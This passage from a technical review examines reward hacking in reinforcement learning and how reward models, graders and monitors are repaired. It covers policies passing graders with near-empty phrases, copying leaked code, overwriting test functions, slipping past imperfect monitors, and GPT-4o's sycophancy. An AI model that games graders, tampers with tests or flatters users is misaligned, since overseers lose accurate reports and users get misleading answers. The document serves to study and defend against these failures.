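The last three columns come from VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality. Subject consistency rises because a nearly still video changes little from frame to frame. By step 500, the reward model gave the generator's videos an average score of 0.75 and real videos 0.55.

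The paper gives a second set of results for a frozen reward model at step 500, with motion in 67% of videos and an image quality of 60.0. It does not explain why the two sets differ. Both show a decline, but the generator mainly lost motion in one and image quality in the other.

The researchers built four frozen reward models using features from different depths of the generator's network, and counted how many updates each lasted before fewer than 30% of videos had clear motion. The best lasted 850 updates and the worst 290. The order matched how strongly each model's scores correlated with image quality on generated videos, but not the models' accuracy on held-out preference pairs. A model with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290 updates, while one with 68.2% lasted 420. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is another reason to test a reward model on outputs from the policy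 it will train.

### Refitting on the generator's latest videos

CoRe updates the reward model's head ten times for every update of the generator. For each head update, the generator makes a new video for a prompt, and the loop takes two real videos for the same prompt from an existing preference data set, one marked as good and one as bad. The loss is

L = softplus(ℓ_gen − ℓ_good) + ½ softplus(ℓ_bad − ℓ_good)

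Here ℓ is a video's score before the reward model maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and softplus(x) means log(1 + exp(x)). Each term is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, with the good real video preferred to the generated one in the first term and to the bad real one in the second.

With the first term alone, the reward model could learn to recognise generated videos by any small artefact, and the generator would learn to remove artefacts whether or not a viewer would care. The second term requires the reward model to rank two real videos, which an artefact detector cannot do, so the reward model has to learn something about quality. The second term also provides a useful gradient when generated videos are hard to tell from real ones. These are plausible arguments for a three-way loss, but the paper reports no run without the second term.

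The loop labels each generated video as worse than the good real video, without anyone judging it. These labels become less accurate as the generator improves. If a generated video is better than the real one, the loss still pushes the generated video's score down.

The generator also needs a target that works when scores shift at every update. An earlier version of the loop aimed for a score of 0.9. The reward model separated real and generated videos only weakly and scored both near 0.55, so the generator never reached the target, and every update pushed it further. CoRe instead uses the current score of the matched good video as the target:

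generator's reward loss = max(0, ℓ_good − ℓ_gen)

If the real video scores 2 and the generated one 1.5, the loss is the difference, 0.5. An update that adds three points to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, the loss is zero and the reward no longer changes the generator, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps.

The term for continued training on real videos also restrains the generator. So does a term the paper calls a kernel anchor, which pulls the reward model's internal features for the generated video towards those for the matched real one.

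### What the updates achieved

Updating the reward model did not by itself prevent reward hacking. With the fixed target of 0.9 and no kernel anchor, the share of videos with clear motion first rose to between 84% and 90%. It then fell to 17% by step 450 at one learning rate and to 19% by step 750 at a lower one. With the best frozen reward model, the share took 850 updates to fall below 30%. The generator's learning rate may have differed between these experiments, but there is no sign that updating alone was safer than freezing.

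The choice of target made a clearer difference. Su and colleagues started several runs from the same partly trained checkpoint and changed only the generator's loss.

| Generator's loss | Videos with clear motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reward training | 68% | 67.9 |
| Fixed target | 57% | 64.1 |
| Target set by the matched real video | 69% | 65.9 |
| The same, with a weak kernel anchor | 85% | 61.5 |
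| The same, with a stronger kernel anchor | 82% | 61.2 |

The kernel anchor increases motion partly because the generator copies the camera and object movement of the matched real video. No run combines the new target and the kernel anchor with a frozen reward model, so the experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from updating the reward model.

The paper's headline results are more favourable. CoRe's total VBench score is 84.92, compared with 83.96 for the original model, and its average on six quality measures is 84.05, compared with 81.4. But the appendix lists the six measures for every run, and no run averages 84.05. The two runs with a kernel anchor average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model. The evidence that CoRe slows the loss of motion is stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos overall.

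Even that evidence comes from short runs. According to the appendix, the generator had 100 updates before the shared checkpoint and 100 after it, although the checkpoint numbers suggest that the runs with a kernel anchor had 200 after it. The loop with the fixed target and the lower learning rate also did well at 200 updates, with clear motion in 78% of its videos, but it later collapsed. CoRe may have prevented such a collapse, or its training may have ended before one could occur.

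### Labels from an answer checker

In mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer and so label every rollout at almost no cost. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these labels to update a process reward model, which scores each part of a response separately. Training such a model normally requires a judgement on every step, and collecting those during a run would be far too expensive. Their method, PRIME, avoids this by defining the reward as

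r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

The reward model π_φ is a language model, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that make it up, so r(y) splits into one reward per token. PRIME fits the total to the checker's verdict of right or wrong and uses each term as the reward for its token. In the experiments β was 0.05, so a token twice as probable under the reward model as under the starting model gets a reward of 0.035.

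At each step, the policy generates four responses to each of 256 prompts. The checker grades them, PRIME updates the reward model on the graded responses, and the policy trains on both the token rewards and the checker's grades. If the reward model begins as a copy of the starting model, every token reward is zero until the first update.

To test the updates, Cui and colleagues also trained a process reward model in advance on about 500,000 extra responses. When they froze it during policy training, its accuracy on the policy's responses started high and gradually fell. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose and the policy did better. A reward model with no advance training, updated from the first step, gave the best results. They suspect it had less mismatch to overcome because it had learned only from the policy's own rollouts.

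The token rewards also helped the policy. After 240 steps, its average score on seven benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on the checker's verdicts alone.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards defined by probability ratios can generalise worse to unfamiliar responses than rewards from a separate output layer, possibly because the ratio-based rewards rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. Frequent updates should reduce this problem by making the policy's latest responses familiar to the reward model. The problem could return if a developer froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their Atari reward models.

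Math-Verify is a program that extracts an answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, often because the answer was in an unusual format. Because of these wrong rejections, Hong and colleagues trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare a response with the reference answer, and used its score as the reward.

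Their method, Cooper, updates this reward model using only the checker's acceptances, which are more reliable than its rejections. For each question, it picks one response that Math-Verify accepts and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. If Math-Verify rejects the rewrite, the two form a pair, with the original preferred. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

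| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated by Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(Hong and colleagues give averages of 54.9 for the Qwen starting model and 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but these do not match the five scores beside them. The table uses the averages of those scores.)

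Of these papers, Cooper has the clearest comparison of frozen and updated reward models. With the frozen model, the training reward rose to nearly 1 around step 120 while the policy's accuracy collapsed. With the updated model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. Yet on a standard test of answer checking, the frozen model's accuracy was 89.4% and the updated model's stayed around 89.7% throughout training.

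It is less clear why the updates worked. Every rejected response in the new pairs is a rewrite of a correct one, so Cooper never labels the exploits that the policy is using. The two responses in a pair may be so alike that the reward model can tell them apart only by checking the answer, which would reduce the influence of everything else. Alternatively, small, constant changes to the reward model may make any one exploit unreliable before the policy can learn it. Repeating the run with pairs made only from the starting model's responses would show whether fresh data matter.

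Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on each model, so a developer who has the checker would lose little by using it directly. Cooper also learns nothing from a question when the checker rejects every response. Those are mostly hard questions, where false positives do the most damage.

### Open-ended tasks

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. The critic compares pairs of responses against written criteria, some of them designed to prevent reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's rollouts from tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that this will also improve its judgement on tasks without them.

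The report credits this process with improvements in creative writing and other areas, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a frozen critic. Some general skills, such as detecting contradictions, may well transfer, but training a critic to spot arithmetic errors doesn't teach it to recognize when too many stories have a galactic theme.

Other developers update the written criteria used to grade responses. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), EvoRubrics trains the policy together with a model that writes the criteria, while Rubric ARM alternates between training the criteria writer and the judge that applies them. Keeping the criteria fixed lowered the research assistant DR Tulu's scores by at most 2 points, while freezing Cooper's reward model lowered scores by 18 to 29 points. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison,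 but fixed written criteria may have been harder to exploit than Cooper's small reward model.

| System | Source of fresh labels | Frozen compared with updated |
|---|---|---|
| CoRe | Existing pairs of real videos; generated videos count as worse | Updating alone also failed; no frozen run with all the other safeguards |
| PRIME | A program that checks final answers | Updated did better |
| Cooper | Responses that a checker accepts, and wrong rewrites of them | Updated did far better |
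| Kimi K2's critic | The policy's rollouts on checkable tasks | No comparison |
| DR Tulu | New criteria from a language model | Fixed criteria did slightly worse |

A developer can also watch for a warning sign, such as responses that keep getting longer without getting better, and recalibrate the reward model only when it appears. This disturbs training less than updating continuously, but by then the policy will already have learned the behavior.

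### When the policy and reward model share an error

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and the models that evaluate them often converge on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. An evaluator reduces many human concerns to a single number, so it can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. New training data from the policy do not help if the labels also fail to distinguish the two, and mutual adaptation may then make the blind spot more stable.

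Suppose a policy starts to end its stories with a moral because the reward model scores such stories too high, and the language model that labels the new pairs also favors them. The labels reinforce the reward model's error, and the policy writes more morals. Eventually every story has a moral, so the new pairs no longer compare stories with and without one. The reward model then stops changing because its predictions match every new label.

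Labels from outside the training loop can keep both the reward model and the policy tied to the real goal. CoRe uses real videos for this, while PRIME and Cooper use reference answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues that the reward for Baichuan M2, a medical model trained with a simulated patient and automatically written criteria, still depends on people, because medical records, conversations and professional standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

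Cooper's results support this reply. Its policy kept improving on benchmarks that were not used in training, which would be unlikely if training had only brought the policy and reward model into agreement. But outside labels can miss some errors. PRIME's checker checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning counts as correct, and the token rewards can reinforce the faulty steps. Benchmarks that mark only final answers would not reveal this. Cooper also inherits mistakes from its checker, Math-Verify. If the policy started using a format that made Math-Verify accept wrong answers, those responses could enter the new pairs as preferred examples.

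The CoRe experiments are harder to reconcile with the reply. The loop that collapsed had outside labels throughout, on pairs of real videos. Su and colleagues restarted it at step 300 with pairs chosen to train the reward model on motion. By step 400, 47% of the restarted loop's videos had clear motion, compared with 78% when the loop continued on the original pairs. The new labels were relevant to the problem, but they ranked real videos and did not identify which of the generator's own videos had too little motion.

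This collapse also differs somewhat from what Wang and colleagues describe. The reward model gave generated and real videos similar scores, so the two networks had not converged on a highly rated exploit. The generator was being trained toward a score it could not reach, and replacing that target helped more than changing the labels.

Updating the reward model on only the latest outputs can also bring back an old error. Once the policy abandons an exploit, the new data no longer contain it, and later updates may gradually raise the exploit's score again. CoRe, PRIME and Cooper all discard earlier rollouts, whereas pooling the data from every round gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

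*Reward Engine* (2026), a more cautious method for AI agents that use tools, repairs the reward using counterexamples before training starts. It checks each repair against all the cases collected so far, then freezes the reward while it is in use. The check guards against old errors, but the frozen reward can't be corrected if the policy finds an exploit that the counterexamples missed. A developer who updates the reward model during training could use the same check by storing past exploits and rescoring them after every few updates.

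## Repairing automatic graders for mathematics and code

Because programs such as Math-Verify reject many right answers, some developers use a language model as the grader. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's response as input, and outputs yes or no. This grader is a simple reward model, and developers can retrain it on its errors like any other.

### A grader that accepted empty answers

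Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a collapsed training run in which Qwen2.5-72B graded a Qwen2.5-7B policy. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar opening lines with nothing after them. The grader marked about 90% of these responses correct.

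The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but this penalty was small compared with the reward of about 0.9 for the bare phrase. Even if the starting model had produced the phrase only once in a million responses, the penalty for producing it 94% of the time would have been about 0.13 points, before any rescaling of the reward.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten near-empty answers to questions from five test sets. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were opening lines such as "Solution", some in other languages. Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. GPT-4o accepted the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 15% to 54% of questions, depending on the test set. This is somewhat lower than the range Cai and colleagues quote for answers with this opening.

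Qwen2.5 graders with 7 or 14 billion parameters combined few false positives with good judgement, while those with 32 or 72 billion accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. As a partial test, they removed the question from the grader's input. This change, which requires no training, cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and there a grader often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

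### Retraining the grader on first sentences

For the retraining, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically a statement that the solver needs to find, for example, the mode, the median and the average. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, checked that none of the ten test phrases was among them, and trained a new grader on the combined 180,000 examples.

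| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any phrase and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, used in the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the added sentences, so comparing them isolates the effect of those sentences. Most of the fall from 66.8% to 0.1% comes from using a smaller model and training it on ordinary graded responses, not from the added sentences. The added sentences removed most of the remaining errors, which were concentrated in the open-ended reasoning questions. On those questions, the rate for "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%, and the rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%.

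The added data contained no punctuation-only answers, so the grader learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. The repair did little harm to ordinary grading. Agreement with human judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.90 with the added data and 0.91 without it. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one public test of graders and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version.

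Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use the retrained graders in reinforcement learning, but they report no training run with one. The false-positive rates suggest that this collapse would not recur. A policy benefits from answering with a bare phrase only if the phrase scores better than an honest attempt. A phrase that the grader accepts 3% of the time would score worse than honest attempts by any policy that gets more than 3% of questions right, but it could still score better on questions that the policy almost never solves.

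The ten phrases are also a weaker test of the grader than a policy's own search for errors. Zhao and colleagues showed that more such phrases are easy to find by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the English phrases. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", on up to half of the questions in a test set. They report these results only for GPT-4o. A policy trained on the new grader might also find errors in longer answers, which none of the added examples cover. Zhao and colleagues leave phrases at the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work, to later research.

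### Which grader errors training can tolerate

How much an error rate of a few per cent matters depends on whether the errors are random. Egashira and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect grader. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could compute every correct answer, so they could track true accuracy throughout training.

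| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical notation | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
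| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The false negatives in the second row were systematic, but the policy could avoid them without exploiting the grader, by dropping the notation. It then learned arithmetic as usual. With near misses, however, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave by about step 50, so nearly all the rewards in a group were equal and the advantages vanished.

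The last two rows show that the error rule alone reveals little about how a policy will exploit it. Both graders accept any response containing a certain word. A policy can start a normal solution with "Certainly" and still calculate correctly. With "python", however, the policies wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result, in place of the working that had produced right answers.

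Egashira and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy could collapse when the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, but only stalled when it accepted them on both sides, even though accepting both is a strictly higher error rate. This is probably because, with errors on both sides, the exact answer is still the safest target for a policy that makes small slips. If the grader accepts only near misses that are too high, the policy gets more reward by aiming high. A developer who starts with two-sided errors and fixes only one side could therefore make the grader more accurate but the policy worse.

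These are artificial errors in a narrow task, and other work mostly agrees that random errors do little harm. Egashira and colleagues cite a finding by Lv and colleagues that training loses little when up to 40% of verdicts are randomly flipped. They also cite Zhu and Kang, who replaced the reference answers with random ones and saw performance collapse completely. The two findings are compatible because right and wrong answers are both unlikely to match a random reference answer, so the reward carries almost no information.

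Cai and colleagues found a case that fits the theory of random errors less well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Right answers were therefore always at least 35 percentage points more likely to pass than wrong ones, so under that theory the policy should have improved, if slowly. Instead, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Errors that depend on format can evidently make a policy worse even when error rates are well within the theory's limits.

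### Rescuing right answers without accepting wrong ones

Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. An obvious repair is to have a small language model reread the rejected answers and accept those it judges correct. They compared this with the checker alone, a language model as the only grader, and a change to the training update. The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks.

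| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model grader | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker with changed update | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

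The language-model grader did worse than the checker with every model, and with Llama it left the policy worse than before training. Appeals also did slightly worse than the plain checker in three of the four cases. Presumably the small model overturned some correct rejections along with the mistaken ones, so the repair reduced false negatives but added false positives, which do more harm.

The changed update uses the appeals only to estimate the checker's false-negative rate, b, which is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 80 answers in a batch, and the small model rereads a tenth of the rejected ones and finds two that are right. That implies about 20 wrong rejections, so b is about 20/(80 + 20), or 0.2. The update gives every accepted answer a weight of b and every rejected answer a weight of b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8.

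A right answer passes the checker 80% of the time and fails 20%, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore works by making wrong answers less likely, and on average it does not penalize right answers for their format. The false-positive rate affects only how strongly training discourages wrong answers, so the developer does not need to know it.

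Cai and colleagues report that this method performed nearly as well as training with a perfect grader in a separate test with injected random errors (10% false positives and 20% false negatives). In the test with format-dependent errors, it raised the score from 17.6% to 31.9%, though the method's assumptions did not hold there.

It is less certain that the gain comes from correcting the errors. The new weights replace GRPO's normalised advantages, so they also change the size of each update and its balance between reward and punishment. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Using similar weights with an error-free grader would show how much of the improvement has another cause.

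### Removing the answers from the coding environment

In programming tasks, the grader usually runs a set of tests, and the policy can earn a reward it doesn't deserve even when the grader reports the results correctly. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of computer work at once. In one of them, CodeWorld, the policy receives a description of a software feature and must implement it across several files. The reward is 1 if all required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

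Some of these environments still contained the finished code, for example in old build files or a second copy of the project. In one early run, the policy exploited such leaks in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Trajectories that exploited a leak were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as those that did not.

The difficulty of the tasks made this worse. The researchers screened CodeWorld with another model, which failed all eight attempts at 2,566 of the 3,104 usable tasks. If one rollout in a group of eight copies the answer and the other seven fail, the algorithm in *Maco-RL* gives the copy an advantage of +1, the largest possible, and each failure −1/7. On most tasks, copying might have been the only behaviour that training could reinforce.

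Retraining a grader would not help here, because the copied code does pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues repaired the environment instead. They deleted the build files, the duplicate source code and the parts of the version history that contained the fixes. They also protected the test files and restored them before grading, so changes to the tests could not affect the score.

They do not report how often copying occurred afterwards. The repair removed the leaks they had identified, but a policy may find others. They also found copying when they evaluated models on two public coding benchmarks, so a developer would have to clean those benchmarks before using them to confirm the repair.

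### Three repairs to a lenient judge

The stable training that Zhang and colleagues report followed a different repair, in a set of office tasks called Claw-Anything. The policy calls software tools to do tasks such as reading email and checking calendars, and a language-model judge provides part of the reward. The judge was too lenient about badly formed tool calls, which the software rejects. At step 93, one trajectory earned the full reward although the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 Claw-Anything trajectories contained rejected calls, which affected 94% of turns, and the reward collapsed.

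Zhang and colleagues tightened the grading so that only successful tool calls counted towards completing a task. Three times, they also went back to an earlier checkpoint and added a rule.

| Restarted from | Added rule | Next failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each badly formed call | Step 146 |
| Step 130 | Halve the length budget and allow 50 turns instead of 150 | Step 187 |
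| Step 170 | End the attempt with no reward at the first badly formed call | None by step 270 |

The first two repairs delayed the collapse until 76 and 57 steps after the restart. The third had lasted 100 steps when the first stage of training ended, which is longer than either of the others but not long enough to rule out a later failure.

Restarting from the same checkpoint without the new rule would have shown whether the rule kept the run stable. Each restart draws new rollouts, so a run might have stayed stable by luck. The rules also accumulated, so it is unclear whether the last one would have been enough by itself.

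Part of the earlier instability may have come from the training procedure rather than the judge. In the next stage of training, with the penalties for bad calls still in place, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling the tasks. When each update used only one kind of task, the Claw-Anything reward fell to zero by step 25, again with failed tool calls. The reward stayed stable when every update mixed all four kinds. They suggest that updates on other tasks had changed how the policy used its tools. The same collapse can therefore occur with a repaired judge.

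On Claw-Eval, a related benchmark with a different judge, the share of tasks the policy completed in all three attempts rose from 60% to 73% over both stages. The training helped, but this result does not show how much the repairs contributed.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A smaller experiment includes the missing controls. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems in an environment with a known loophole, which let the model's code replace the function that tests it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to use the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because of the loophole. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the test function. With the loophole closed, the same training produced almost no such answers.

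Developers cannot close a loophole they have not found, and some loopholes are hard to close. They can instead use a monitor to flag suspicious answers during training, then either lower the reward for a flagged answer or exclude it from the update. The researchers tried both methods with several monitors, using three random seeds for each setting.

With a perfect monitor, penalising the exploits it flagged kept exploitation at about zero, while discarding them let it rise to 0.9%. Both methods also led to better programming than closing the loophole did, which the researchers did not expect and could not explain. A perfect monitor is mainly a theoretical benchmark because it needs the true test results, and a developer who has those could use them as the reward.

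Discarding failed more often when the monitors were imperfect. One monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and it was right about 80% of the time during training. With this probe, none of the three runs with penalties learned the exploit, but one run with discarding did. Another monitor, a language model, was only about 50% accurate. Penalties still protected against the exploit, but two of the three runs with discarding learned it. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties.

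A simple calculation suggests why. Let c be the share of exploits the monitor catches, and suppose that a missed exploit scores 1, a penalised one scores 0, and the other answers to the same problem score m on average. With penalties, an exploit scores 1 − c on average, so training discourages it when c is greater than 1 − m. If the policy solves 20% of problems without exploits, catching more than 80% of exploits is enough. If caught exploits are discarded instead, they have no effect on training, but each missed one still scores above average. Training therefore slightly favours the exploit unless c is 1, and a better monitor only slows its spread.

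This also explains how a monitor with 50% accuracy could help. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse than the probe when used with penalties. One of its three runs learned the exploit, so exploitation averaged 15%. As with graders, overall accuracy does not distinguish missed exploits from false alarms.

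The calculation does not explain the 0.9% with a perfect monitor, where discarding should have removed every reward for the exploit. The likely cause is answers that were correct but also replaced the tests. The monitor did not flag them because they were correct, so training continued to reinforce replacing the tests.

When the monitor mistakenly flags an honest answer, a penalty lowers that answer's reward, while discarding the answer only wastes it. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with discarding scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

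Three seeds are a small sample when most runs either avoided the exploit completely or ended with 40% to 60% exploitation. A setting that fails in a third of runs would still produce three clean runs in a row 30% of the time, so the probe's perfect record with penalties is encouraging but not conclusive. Policies can also learn to satisfy an imperfect monitor while still exploiting the reward. In the runs that learned the exploit, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, but there were too few of these runs to establish the cause.

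## User ratings as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retraining can correct a reward model only if the new labels are more accurate than its existing scores. A gold model guarantees this in simulations, but ratings from ordinary users may be less accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI used user ratings as one of the rewards for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

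### OpenAI's account

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave more detail about the training on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

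OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

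Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination could still have been harmful. Suppose the old rewards scored an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.3 points after any one change, but after all three it trails by 0.1, and training starts to favour flattery.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up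 by flattering users would do well on them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but none of these changes would remove user ratings from training.

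### What outsiders could confirm

People outside OpenAI could see the model's behaviour. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, also described the temporary change to the system prompt. But nobody outside the company could retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and OpenAI published no such comparison, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but has not been tested publicly.

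The best additional evidence comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's own account, though it also comes from people inside the company.

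OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel to discuss it.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it cannot explain the March version's sycophancy. Either another reward had a similar bias, or ratings had already influenced training in some other way. OpenAI's first post does describe ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but Willison read the second post as announcing their first use of this kind. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, read it the same way, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him as saying that using thumbs-up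 data at all is risky.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, reduced sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. Some users then complained that it was cold.

### A worked example of labeller bias

Suppose a user's question includes a mistaken belief. One answer corrects the belief and another agrees with it. Labellers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, no matter how many of them judge the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favour of the wrong answer.

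| Labels for the pair | Chance that most labels favour the right answer | Fitted gap in about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| 101 | 2% | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| 1,001 | Less than one in a billion | 0.3 to 0.5 |

With 11 labels, the reward model has a fair chance of ranking the answers correctly by luck. More labels remove that chance and increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

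Policy training then enlarges the bias. If the starting model agrees with the mistaken belief 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 94% of the time. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons of this policy's answers does not reduce the bias. About one random pair in eight contains both kinds of answer, and labellers still choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, so the refitted reward gap remains 0.41.

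Held-out accuracy also favors the biased reward model over a corrected one, so a developer who used it to choose between them would reject the correction. On pairs labelled by the same people, the biased model is 60% accurate, while a model that scored the right answer higher would be 40% accurate.

Having labellers check the facts can correct a policy's bias towards agreeing with users when collecting more labels does not. If checking reduced the labellers' preference for the answer that agrees with the user from 60% to 45%, the optimal policy would agree only 3% of the time.

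### How often labels favour agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend this reasoning to prompts with many possible answers. They prove that, if the reward model can represent the labellers' preferences exactly, whether a small amount of training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user.

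That average can favour the correction even when agreement wins more comparisons. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, while a tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. If all ten are equally common, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but the correction scores 0.09 points higher on average. A little training would therefore reduce agreement, but longer training would increase it, because the policy can drop the absurd answer and keep the other nine.

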